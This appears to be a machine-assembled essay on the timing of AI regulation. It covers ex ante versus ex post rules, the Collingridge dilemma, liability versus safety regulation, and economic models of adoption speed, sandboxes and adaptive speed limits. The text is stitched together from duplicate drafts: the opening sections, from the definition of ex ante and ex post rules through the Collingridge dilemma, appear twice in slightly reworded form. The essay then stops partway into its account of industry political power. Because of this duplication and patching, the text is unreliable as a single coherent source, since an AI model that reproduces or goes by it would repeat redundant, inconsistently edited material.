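# Can governments regulate AI after deployment, or only before firms grow powerful?

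## What does it mean to regulate before or after, and why is the timing hard?

Governments regulate a technology by limiting what its makers and users may do, and they can act before or after problems appear. An ex ante rule (Latin for "from before") applies before harm occurs, such as a licence, a required test or a ban. An ex post intervention ("from after") comes after harm or market dominance has appeared, such as a fine, a recall, a break-up or a court judgment that makes a firm pay. Regulators of medicines, cars and power stations have faced this choice for generations. It now divides people who work on artificial intelligence (AI), most sharply over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few firms that build them.

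Drugs are regulated both before and after they go on sale. In the United States, a company must first test a new drug and send the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where a team of physicians, chemists and statisticians decides whether the benefits outweigh the known risks. The company can start selling the drug only if they do, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. In a recall, a firm removes a product that people are already using, whether on its own initiative, at the FDA's request or under the FDA's order, according to the agency's *Recalls Background and Definitions*. "Accelerated approval" combines the two approaches. The FDA may allow a drug for a serious illness to be sold on early evidence, on condition that its maker keeps running trials, and may withdraw the approval if the results are disappointing.

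Even when regulators intervene after a product is on sale, they need an existing law that lets them act. Until 1938, US law didn't require drugs to be tested for safety before sale. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved a standard antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. It checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the drug, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the stock only because it was misbranded, since "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case.

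Regulating after harm occurs also comes too late for the first victims. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski for the view that rules set in advance can prevent harms from AI, while lawsuits can often only compensate for them.

### Before or after what?

People who argue about regulating AI "early" or "late" shift between three reference points: deployment, when a developer makes a model available for use outside its own testing; the first serious harm; and the point at which the developer has enough political weight to stop or reshape a law. The last is harder to date than deployment because political power builds up gradually, and a government may learn that a firm has it only when the firm blocks or reshapes a law.

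The same law can come before some of these moments and after others. The US drug law of 1938 came after the elixir had killed patients, but since then it has required manufacturers to prove that each new drug is safe before selling it. The bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, an official history of the law, and public outcry over the deaths pushed it through. So visible harm can break an existing political deadlock, which is some comfort to those who expect to regulate late, though the harm has to happen first.

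In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Donald Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that officials feared hackers could use such models to attack critical computer networks. The government acted after deployment but in response to a feared harm, so regulating after deployment is not the same as regulating ex post, meaning after harm occurs, although people often use the two phrases interchangeably. The same month Trump signed an order for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. That check comes before deployment, but it was introduced after the leading developers had grown large, and the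 order described participation as voluntary, so it did not impose a duty.

In the US states, AI deployment and industry influence both seem to have come before the law. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state committee reports, found that policy discussions began only after AI systems were in wide use, that industry had disproportionate influence on the discussions, and that the committees hardly considered slowing or refusing adoption.

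### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or will come, and they must be able to change the technology to prevent them. People seldom have the knowledge and the ability at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

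Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, set out Collingridge's dilemma as a formal argument. Either a society tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences, and fails because the predictions are unreliable, or it reacts to consequences as they unfold, and fails because the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge called these the prediction horn and the control horn of the dilemma. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design or use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, decades later, the change was hard to make.

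AI has already shown both the difficulty of predicting harms early and the difficulty of controlling them late. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued a rule on "deep synthesis" (its term for synthetic media such as deepfakes) on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, argues that the rule quickly became obsolete because the regulator had not anticipated mass use of generative AI and had to write new measures within a year. However, Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that China's first algorithm rules gave officials practical experience with AI companies and a registration system that they later adapted for generative AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent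 only once the systems were in wide use. It adds that regulation is delayed further by the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

Croy thought the dilemma was a false choice, because most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and hindsight. The electric car was new in 1990, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. History also counts against the strongest version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that industrial democracies did bring many technological risks under control over the following decades, usually after a lag. For example, they cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Control was easiest where people already understood how the harm occurred, as with a known pollutant, or where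 a few competent operators built precaution into the whole system, as in nuclear power. Civil aviation was similar, with more sites but standard designs.

The article lists AI among the hard cases because the term is loosely defined and covers many activities with different risks. Frontier AI is a narrower target. A handful of firms build it, so a regulator has something like the short list of sites that helped in regulating nuclear power. I would therefore not apply the article's verdict on AI directly to frontier developers.

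## What does it mean to regulate before or after, and why is the timing hard?

Governments regulate a technology by limiting what its makers and users may do, and they can act before or after problems appear. An ex ante rule (Latin for "from before") is a duty that applies before harm occurs, such as a licence, a required test or a ban. An ex post intervention ("from after") is government action once harm or market dominance has appeared, such as a fine, a recall, a break-up or a court judgment ordering a firm to pay. Regulators of medicines, cars and power stations have long faced this choice. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree about it too, most sharply over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few firms that build them.

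The United States regulates medicines both before and after they go on sale. A company must first test a new drug and send the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which allows sales only if it decides that the benefits outweigh the known risks, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. In a recall, a firm removes a product that is already on the market. It may do so on its own initiative, at the FDA's request or under the FDA's order, as the agency's *Recalls Background and Definitions* explains. "Accelerated approval" combines the two approaches. A drug for a serious illness may reach patients on early evidence, on condition that its maker keeps running trials, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if those trials do not confirm the drug's benefit.

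Even intervening after a product is on sale (ex post) requires a law written beforehand. Until 1938, US law required no safety tests before sale. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved a standard antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. It checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the stock only because "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none, which made it misbranded. If the company had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no case.

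Regulation after deployment also comes too late for the first victims. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski for the view that rules made in advance can prevent harm from AI, while a lawsuit may only compensate for it.

### Before or after what?

Regulation can be early or late relative to three different events, and arguments about AI switch between them. One is deployment, when a developer makes a model available for use outside its own testing. Another is the first serious harm. The third is the point at which the developer has enough political influence to stop or reshape a law. This point is harder to date than deployment because political power builds gradually, and a government may learn that a firm has it only when the firm blocks or changes a law.

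A single law can come before some of these moments and after others. The US drug law of 1938 came after the elixir had killed patients, but since then it has required manufacturers to prove each new drug safe before selling it. According to the FDA's *Part II*, an official history of the law, the bill had stalled in Congress for five years before public outcry over the deaths pushed it through. A visible harm can therefore break an existing political deadlock, which is some grim comfort to those who expect to regulate late.

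In June 2026, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them to comply with a directive from President Donald Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that officials feared hackers could use such models to attack critical computer networks. The government acted after deployment, but in response to a harm it feared. Regulating after deployment therefore differs from intervening ex post, or after harm has occurred, although people often use the two phrases interchangeably. The same month, Trump signed an order for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. This vetting takes place before deployment, but the order came after the leading developers had grown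 large, and it described participation as voluntary.

In the US states, deployment and industry influence both seem to have come before the law. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state committee reports, found that policy discussions began only after AI systems were in wide use, that industry had disproportionate influence on them, and that slowing or refusing adoption hardly came up.

### The Collingridge dilemma

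The standard account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or will come, and be able to change the technology to prevent them. They seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes his explanation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

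*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the timing problem as a formal argument. Either a society tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences, and fails because the predictions are unreliable, or it reacts to consequences as they unfold, and fails because the technology has become rigid. Collingridge called these the prediction horn and the control horn of the dilemma. His example was the car. In 1908 its design or use would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Change was hard by the time everybody could see these problems, decades later.

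AI has already produced examples of both horns of the dilemma. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued a rule on "deep synthesis" (its term for synthetic media such as deepfakes) on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats the rule as a case of rapid obsolescence because it did not anticipate mass use of generative AI, and the regulator had to write new measures within a year. This illustrates the prediction horn, but the early work was still partly useful. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that China's first algorithm rules gave officials practical experience with AI companies and a registration system that they later adapted for generative AI. On the control horn, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes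 that many risks of generative AI became apparent only once the systems were in wide use. It adds that regulation is delayed further by the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

Croy thought the dilemma was a false choice because knowledge comes by degrees, and many technologies fall between total ignorance and hindsight. The electric car still counted as new in 1990, for instance, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. The historical record also counts against the strongest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial democracies brought many technological risks under control in the decades after Collingridge wrote, often after a lag. For example, they cleaned up cars after putting millions of dirty ones on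 the road. Control came more easily where the mechanism of harm was already familiar, as with a known pollutant, or where competent operators built precaution into the whole system, as in nuclear power and civil aviation.

The article lists AI among the hard cases because one loosely defined name covers many activities with different risks. Frontier AI is a narrower target, built by a handful of firms. Nuclear power was governable partly because it had a short list of sites and operators, so the article's conclusion about AI in general may not apply to frontier developers. But letting control lag behind and then catch up counts as success only where the damage involves no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible, and a regulator does not know at the start whether AI's harms will meet those conditions.

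Collingridge himself did not think control was hopeless. He advised societies to prefer "corrigible" decisions, those whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. In 1908 no one could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes, because no one knew they would matter. Collingridge offered his advice because societies lack foresight, but following it requires some. That objection seems right, but it weakens the remedy less than Croy suggests, because a regulator that cannot name the coming harm can often still tell which of two options would be harder to reverse.

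### Three kinds of entrenchment

The control horn depends on entrenchment, which means that a firm or technology has become hard to restrain. Entrenchment includes several different obstacles, and a government that can overcome one may be unable to overcome another.

Technical entrenchment means that nobody can recall the product. The FDA's inspectors had a finite number of bottles to find, but anyone can copy, alter and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. *The Moral Check* (2026) notes that taking a model down from a public model-sharing site cannot recover the derivatives that others have already made from it. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on servers it controls, which is why Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within days.

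Economic entrenchment means that others have come to depend on the technology or the firm. Collingridge, quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma* (2018), wrote of technologies that become "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that control is extremely difficult. Changing one developed technology then requires changing many others that have grown up around it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he found in the least flexible technologies, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He was describing nuclear power and high-rise housing, but the data centres behind frontier AI fit the description fairly well.

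Political entrenchment means that the firm or its industry can block a law. In the United States, the most visible tool for this is the super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. According to *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, fear of the AI industry's spending could plausibly paralyse Congress, but a public backlash against AI is just as easy to imagine, so entrenchment is a risk and not yet a settled fact.

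The three need not arrive together. A small laboratory with no lobbyists can publish an open-weight model, and within a day no government can retrieve it. Wealth also doesn't automatically bring influence. Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace company, was a huge part of its country's economy but could not prevent the state from fining it $2.8 billion.

### China waits, the West legislates?

A common contrast between China and the West builds on that gap between wealth and influence. On this view, China can let technology firms grow, watch what they do and then crack down, because no company is strong enough to stop the Communist Party. Western governments can't count on that advantage and must regulate early, because if they wait, the industry will use its money to defeat the rules through lobbying.

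Singer and Sheehan describe a period of minimal regulation and heavy investment in Chinese AI from 2017 to early 2020, followed by a crackdown on the technology sector that lasted until late 2022. The authorities suspended the stock-market listing of the financial technology firm Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba, and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after its US listing. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* makes the stronger claim that only China has successfully broken up technology companies, and that Washington or Brussels might be unwilling to accept the damage that came with it.

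Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, gives the clearest reasoning for the Western half. He describes regulation as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn about a technology, and the industry, which uses that time to gather political strength. If the technology were well understood, policymakers could impose good rules before the industry grew. With AI, nobody yet knows what the good rules are, so even the best argument for regulating early runs into the difficulty of prediction.

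The contrast simplifies what governments do. China screens some AI services before launch, under what Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* calls a licensing regime. The word "waits" also suggests too deliberate a plan. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control when they believe the country is behind in technology or its economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong.

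The claim about Western governments confuses what they did with why they did it. The United States has often acted late against powerful firms. The Lowy Institute traces the West's early texts on AI to a concern with risks and rights. Those texts include the non-binding AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Union's AI Act, which came two years later. Analysts cite fear of future lobbying as a reason to act early, but legislators may not have shared that fear.

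By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). *The Great American Tech Crackdown Is Looking Like China's*, a commentary, likened this to Beijing's treatment of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whose speech on how the state should regulate finance preceded the halt to Ant's listing. It concedes that matters in America "are not that bad yet". The episode still counts against the view that a Western government cannot act against an AI developer once it is rich, although an executive directive does not have to survive lobbying as a bill in Congress does.

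## When harms are unknown, should a regulator wait or act first?

Even if politics let a government act as easily against a rich firm as against a new one, it would still have to choose between imposing a rule before any harm occurs and making the firm pay for harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), set out the standard tests for that choice.

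Courts order firms to compensate victims only after harm occurs, but economists expect this liability to make firms careful beforehand, because a firm that knows it will pay for its accidents has reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents. According to Shavell, whether a government should rely on liability depends on four things: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much liability and regulation each cost to run.

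### Shavell's tests and a catastrophic harm

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it has the advantage when the firm understands its own activity better than officials do. If officials know more, they can write the precautions into a rule. An AI developer has trained and tested its model, which favors liability for everyday harms. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe, because the developer doesn't know the odds either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats AI risk as a case of Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for a risk whose probability nobody can estimate. That uncertainty weakens ex ante rules, as Collingridge's prediction horn implies, but it also weakens liability, because a developer that cannot estimate a harm cannot weigh it against the cost of preventing it.

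A firm's ability to pay matters more. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it could not pay the damages a court might award. For example, suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage (the figures are invented). Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the firm can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A $5 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be worth its cost to society, but the firm would rationally decline it.

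A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this weakness in liability among the main reasons why frontier AI firms underinvest in safety. It would make the firms jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what any one of them could pay. Trout (2024) considers risks that no insurer could cover, up to human extinction, after which few if any parties could be held to account. Trout proposes a government indemnity that developers must buy, for a fee that rises with the level of risk estimated by surveyed experts. Because developers pay the fee before any harm occurs, this fix for liability is itself an ex ante rule for the most extreme risks.

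The threat of damages deters a firm from a wider range of harms as it grows, because a large developer can pay for accidents that would bankrupt a start-up. But no company has enough assets to cover the worst cases.

A firm may also avoid a lawsuit because its victims cannot tell who harmed them or cannot prove their case. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that many AI harms should be traceable to a specific system and company, unlike the diffuse harms of greenhouse gases. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, points out that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. Victims would still have to show that the developer failed in that duty, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes reforms that would presume an AI system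 defective unless its developer proves otherwise, or would remove the need to show fault. These reforms would help victims win but would not make the developer any more able to pay damages.

Liability can cost less to run than regulation because courts examine a firm's conduct only after a harm, while inspectors have to check it whether or not anyone gets hurt, as Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model. Lawsuits themselves are expensive, though. The parties appear to spend more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, according to Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*. I doubt either point matters much for frontier AI, since there are only a handful of firms to inspect and the cost of inspecting them is trivial compared with that of a catastrophe.

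For catastrophic harms, the developer's inability to pay outweighs the other considerations and favours rules in advance. Shavell similarly concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects to a proposal by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung to use liability to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks that other people bear. This argument is persuasive where the developer expects to be sued and could pay. It is least persuasive for one of Weil's own examples, an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon. A government can also combine the two approaches by requiring tests and leaving liability to cover what the tests miss.

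### Two ways of learning

Shavell's tests work best when somebody understands the risk. Four more recent economic models assume that the harms are unknown at first, and their results depend on how people learn about them. People can learn by doing, which means discovering the harms by using the technology, or by waiting, which means discovering them through time and research without wider use.

In an example with invented numbers, a technology can be used for two periods and yields a benefit of 10 in each. There is a 0.2 probability that it is harmful, in which case it also does 60 in damage in every period of use. While nobody knows whether it is harmful, a period of use is worth 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2 on average, so a government that could never find out would not allow it.

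Now suppose the government can learn after the first period whether the technology is safe. If it releases the technology at once and can withdraw it later, the first period is worth −2 and the second is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the government keeps the technology only if it is safe. The total is 6. If it cannot withdraw the technology, each period is worth −2, for a total of −4. If the government waits, it gets 0 in the first period. When time alone reveals whether the technology is safe, the second period is still worth 8, so the total is 8. When only use reveals it, the government learns nothing by waiting, continues to refuse release, and ends with 0.

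| Policy | Time alone reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdrawal possible | 6 | 6 |
| Release now, withdrawal impossible | −4 | −4 |
| Wait one period | 8 | 0 |

If a regulator can learn about a technology's harms over time without the technology being in use, waiting is better than releasing it. If the regulator can learn about them only through use, release is better, but only as long as the government can still withdraw the technology.

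### The case for going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that can learn only by waiting whether a new technology is harmful. Each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across the economy, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, the damage in each sector is proportional to the technology's capability, and some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

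A sector should then adopt the new technology once

output gained now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss,

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is in store, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the lasting loss is the value of everything that a trapped sector would lose from then on. As quiet years pass, μ falls and the right-hand side shrinks. Sectors with little potential for damage adopt first and the dangerous ones last. Adoption is therefore gradual, and it picks up speed only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

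Their most surprising result is that faster growth in a technology may justify adopting it more slowly. Damage rises with capability, so a sector trapped with a faster-growing technology loses more. And if the eventual gains are enormous, a delay of a few years is a small loss by comparison. Early on, faster growth can instead justify faster adoption, when it mainly widens the new technology's lead over the old one.

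In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20% probability of a disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

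Those figures are too uncertain to use as a timetable for AI. The calculation discounts future output at 4% a year. Growth of 3.8% is so close to that rate that a permanent loss is valued at 500 times its yearly size, against about 71 times when growth is 2.6%. The extra 20 years depend a good deal on that discount rate, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the true values are hugely uncertain. Their numbers also imply that a regulator learns slowly by waiting. One year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one from 20% to about 19%, and it takes twenty such years to lower it to about 8%.

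In the model, the case for a regulator is that private firms bear only some of the damage they cause, so left alone they adopt AI too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform. A tax on AI use, set separately for each sector, would correct both problems, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage in each sector. A government without that knowledge can still do some good by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

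### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption about learning mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced it and reached nearly the opposite advice. In Gans's model, harm can appear only where people use the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of potential users who have it, so at half scale the chance is 50%. If no harm appears, the estimated chance that the technology is harmful falls from 20% to about 11% after one period at half scale, or to zero after one period at full scale.

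When the government can reverse adoption, the best policy in this model is to block the technology if harm is too likely and otherwise release it fully, because a bigger release teaches more. Learning also justifies accepting a higher probability of harm. With a yield of 10 and a cost of 60, a government that learned nothing would accept a probability of up to 10/60, or about 0.17. One that learns, and that values both periods equally, should accept up to 20/70, or about 0.29. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft has a sign error; the derivation beneath it gives this figure.) The illustration's probability of 0.2 lies between these two limits, which is why release is worth 6 there even though the first period loses money on average.

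If adoption is irreversible, Gans finds grounds for some of Acemoglu and Lensman's caution. A government inclined to approve a release should hold back part of it, so that less has been irreversibly adopted if the government later learns of harm. A government mildly inclined to refuse may find a partial release worthwhile for what it would learn. In the illustration, harm is too likely for that. The best partial release, at 40% of full scale, still loses 0.4, so the government does better not to start.

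Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", and thinks it works where test conditions resemble real use, as with medicines or building materials. It works badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have broad effects on behaviour once everyone uses it.

Some harms from frontier AI can be studied before release, while others appear only in use. Experts can learn something by taking time before release to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They can't learn from laboratory tests what happens to schools when every pupil has a chatbot. But when a harm is catastrophic, the first warning from use may be the catastrophe itself. In the illustration, a harmful technology does 60 of damage before the government withdraws it, which society can absorb. If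 the damage were above 90, with everything else unchanged, releasing the technology to learn about it would no longer be worthwhile.

### Test on a few people first

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles quote this remark in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and start from a problem it raises, which is that developers tend to be more optimistic about their product than everyone else. In their model, neither the developer nor society knows how harmful an AI system is, but the developer thinks harm is less likely than society does, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes.

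Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm that a firm imposes on others. A tax on the actual damage would work perfectly here if the developer and society agreed on the probability of harm, because the developer would bear society's losses as its own. It fails when they disagree. Suppose the developer in the illustration collects the whole yield of 10 and would owe a tax of 60 in any period when harm occurred. Society puts the probability of harm at 20% and expects a loss of 2 a period. The developer puts it at 5%, so it expects to owe 0.05 × 60 = 3 and make a profit of 7, and it goes ahead with the release even though the tax rate is exactly right.

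The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. But the right tax also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks the system is and what it hopes to learn from a trial, and the regulator can't observe either. Asking developers wouldn't help, because pessimists would pay less, so every developer would have a reason to feign pessimism.

A limit on the number of users avoids the problem because it binds optimists and pessimists alike. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator allow immediate release when the risk looks small and require a trial with a limited number of users, often called a sandbox, when it looks large. The regulator then uses the trial's results to approve a general release or order a withdrawal. In their model, this approach produces the best outcome society could reach, even under limited liability, which undermines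 a tax on damage.

In the illustration, suppose that a sandbox trial on a tenth of users reveals the truth for certain. It loses 0.2 on average in the first period and secures the 8 in the second. The total of 7.8 beats both full release and waiting in a world where only use reveals harm. Under Gans's assumption, the same trial would catch a real harm only one time in ten. A clean result would leave the probability of harm at about 18%, still too high to go ahead, so the trial would lose 0.2 without changing the decision. The case for sandboxes thus depends on how much a small trial reveals, which is probably quite a lot about a model's dangerous abilities and much less about its effects on a whole society.

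Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its social risks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as a trial of this kind. The project shows that limited release is practicable, but it falls short of their theory, in which the regulator, not the optimistic developer, decides how large the trial is and what happens afterwards.

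*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), by the same economist, is more favourable to ex post intervention. It compares bans on use, bans on research, taxes and liability for a technology that can develop along two competing paths. Liability outperforms ex ante restrictions in many scenarios, because firms that face it take account of harms that nobody has confirmed yet, whereas officials in the model can tax or ban only what they already know to be harmful. But Gans assumes that everyone has the same estimate of the risk, and that the harm is small enough for a sufficiently improved technology to be worth having despite it. Neither assumption fits a catastrophe, so the result supports liability mainly for ordinary harms, where Shavell's tests already favoured it.

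### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can undo a release. If it cannot, they find that a trial adds nothing, so the regulator should allow technologies that look beneficial on average and forbid the rest. That seems too stark, since even after a small release that cannot be undone, the regulator can still decide whether to allow a large one.

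Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model that situation. In each period a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. Evidence about the danger arrives as the scale rises and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing than society to take risks because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests diverge from society's, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

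They find that this policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes from period to period with the evidence. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything. If it goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If it holds back, it must see some reason for caution, and when even a firm with a taste for risk prefers to slow down, society also gains from the slower pace. No policy can guarantee more than this, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

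Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is "time-consistent", at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no other way to continue that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Such a policy needs no binding promise. A five-year freeze, for example, is not time-consistent, because the regulator would want to lift it if reassuring evidence arrived in the second year.

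The paper describes three ways a policy can fail. A firm that expects the regulator to change its mind may stall or rush ahead to influence the next policy. The regulator may have designed the policy for possibilities it has since ruled out. Or, once the technology has reached a larger scale, the regulator may no longer have a reason to follow through. An adaptive cap avoids all three because it is always the cap the regulator would choose given the evidence so far.

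In the illustration, a cap of one tenth in the first period would be worth 6.8 even if that tenth could never be withdrawn, again assuming that a trial of this size reveals the truth. Full irreversible release is worth −4. Going slowly may also help by giving researchers and lawmakers time to make the technology less harmful, which the basic model leaves out.

The theorems don't determine how high the cap should be for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that, and who should set and enforce it, to democratic debate. They also judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. That is some evidence for learning by doing, but it is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because a few years without one should change a sensible estimate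 of the risk very little, as Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers show.

All four models assume that the regulator can still act once it has learned about the harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, some sectors can become stuck with the new technology, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's, nobody can scale it back, but in both the government can always stop it from spreading further. In Gans's reversible case, the government withdraws the technology when harm appears, and in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator withdraws it after a bad trial. In the illustration, the power to withdraw accounts for the whole difference between 6 and −4. The models treat any limit on that power as a property of the technology, but a firm that has grown too strong in the meantime may also limit it. Time-consistency concerns whether the regulator would still want to act, assuming that it could, so it does not cover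 this case.

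## Does a growing AI industry become too powerful to regulate?

In Callander's *Regulating AI*, a technology becomes harder to withdraw over time because the industry that makes it gains the political power to keep it in use.

### How growth becomes political power

Steven Callander, of Stanford University, assumes, like Gans, that learning comes mostly from use, so a regulator learns faster when the industry grows faster. But growth also makes the industry politically stronger. Holding the industry back would protect the regulator's power but slow its learning. Callander offers no data or formal model, and he doesn't estimate whether the regulator's knowledge or the industry's political power grows faster, which determines whether the regulator can learn enough to act before the industry becomes too powerful to regulate.

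He measures an industry's power by the votes it can deliver to politicians, directly or indirectly, rather than by its wealth. That power depends on how many voters work in the industry or its supply chain, whether those voters live where they can swing an election, how sympathetic the public is to the industry's message, and how much money it has. A carmaker with plants in several marginal districts could have more influence than a richer firm with one campus in a safe seat.

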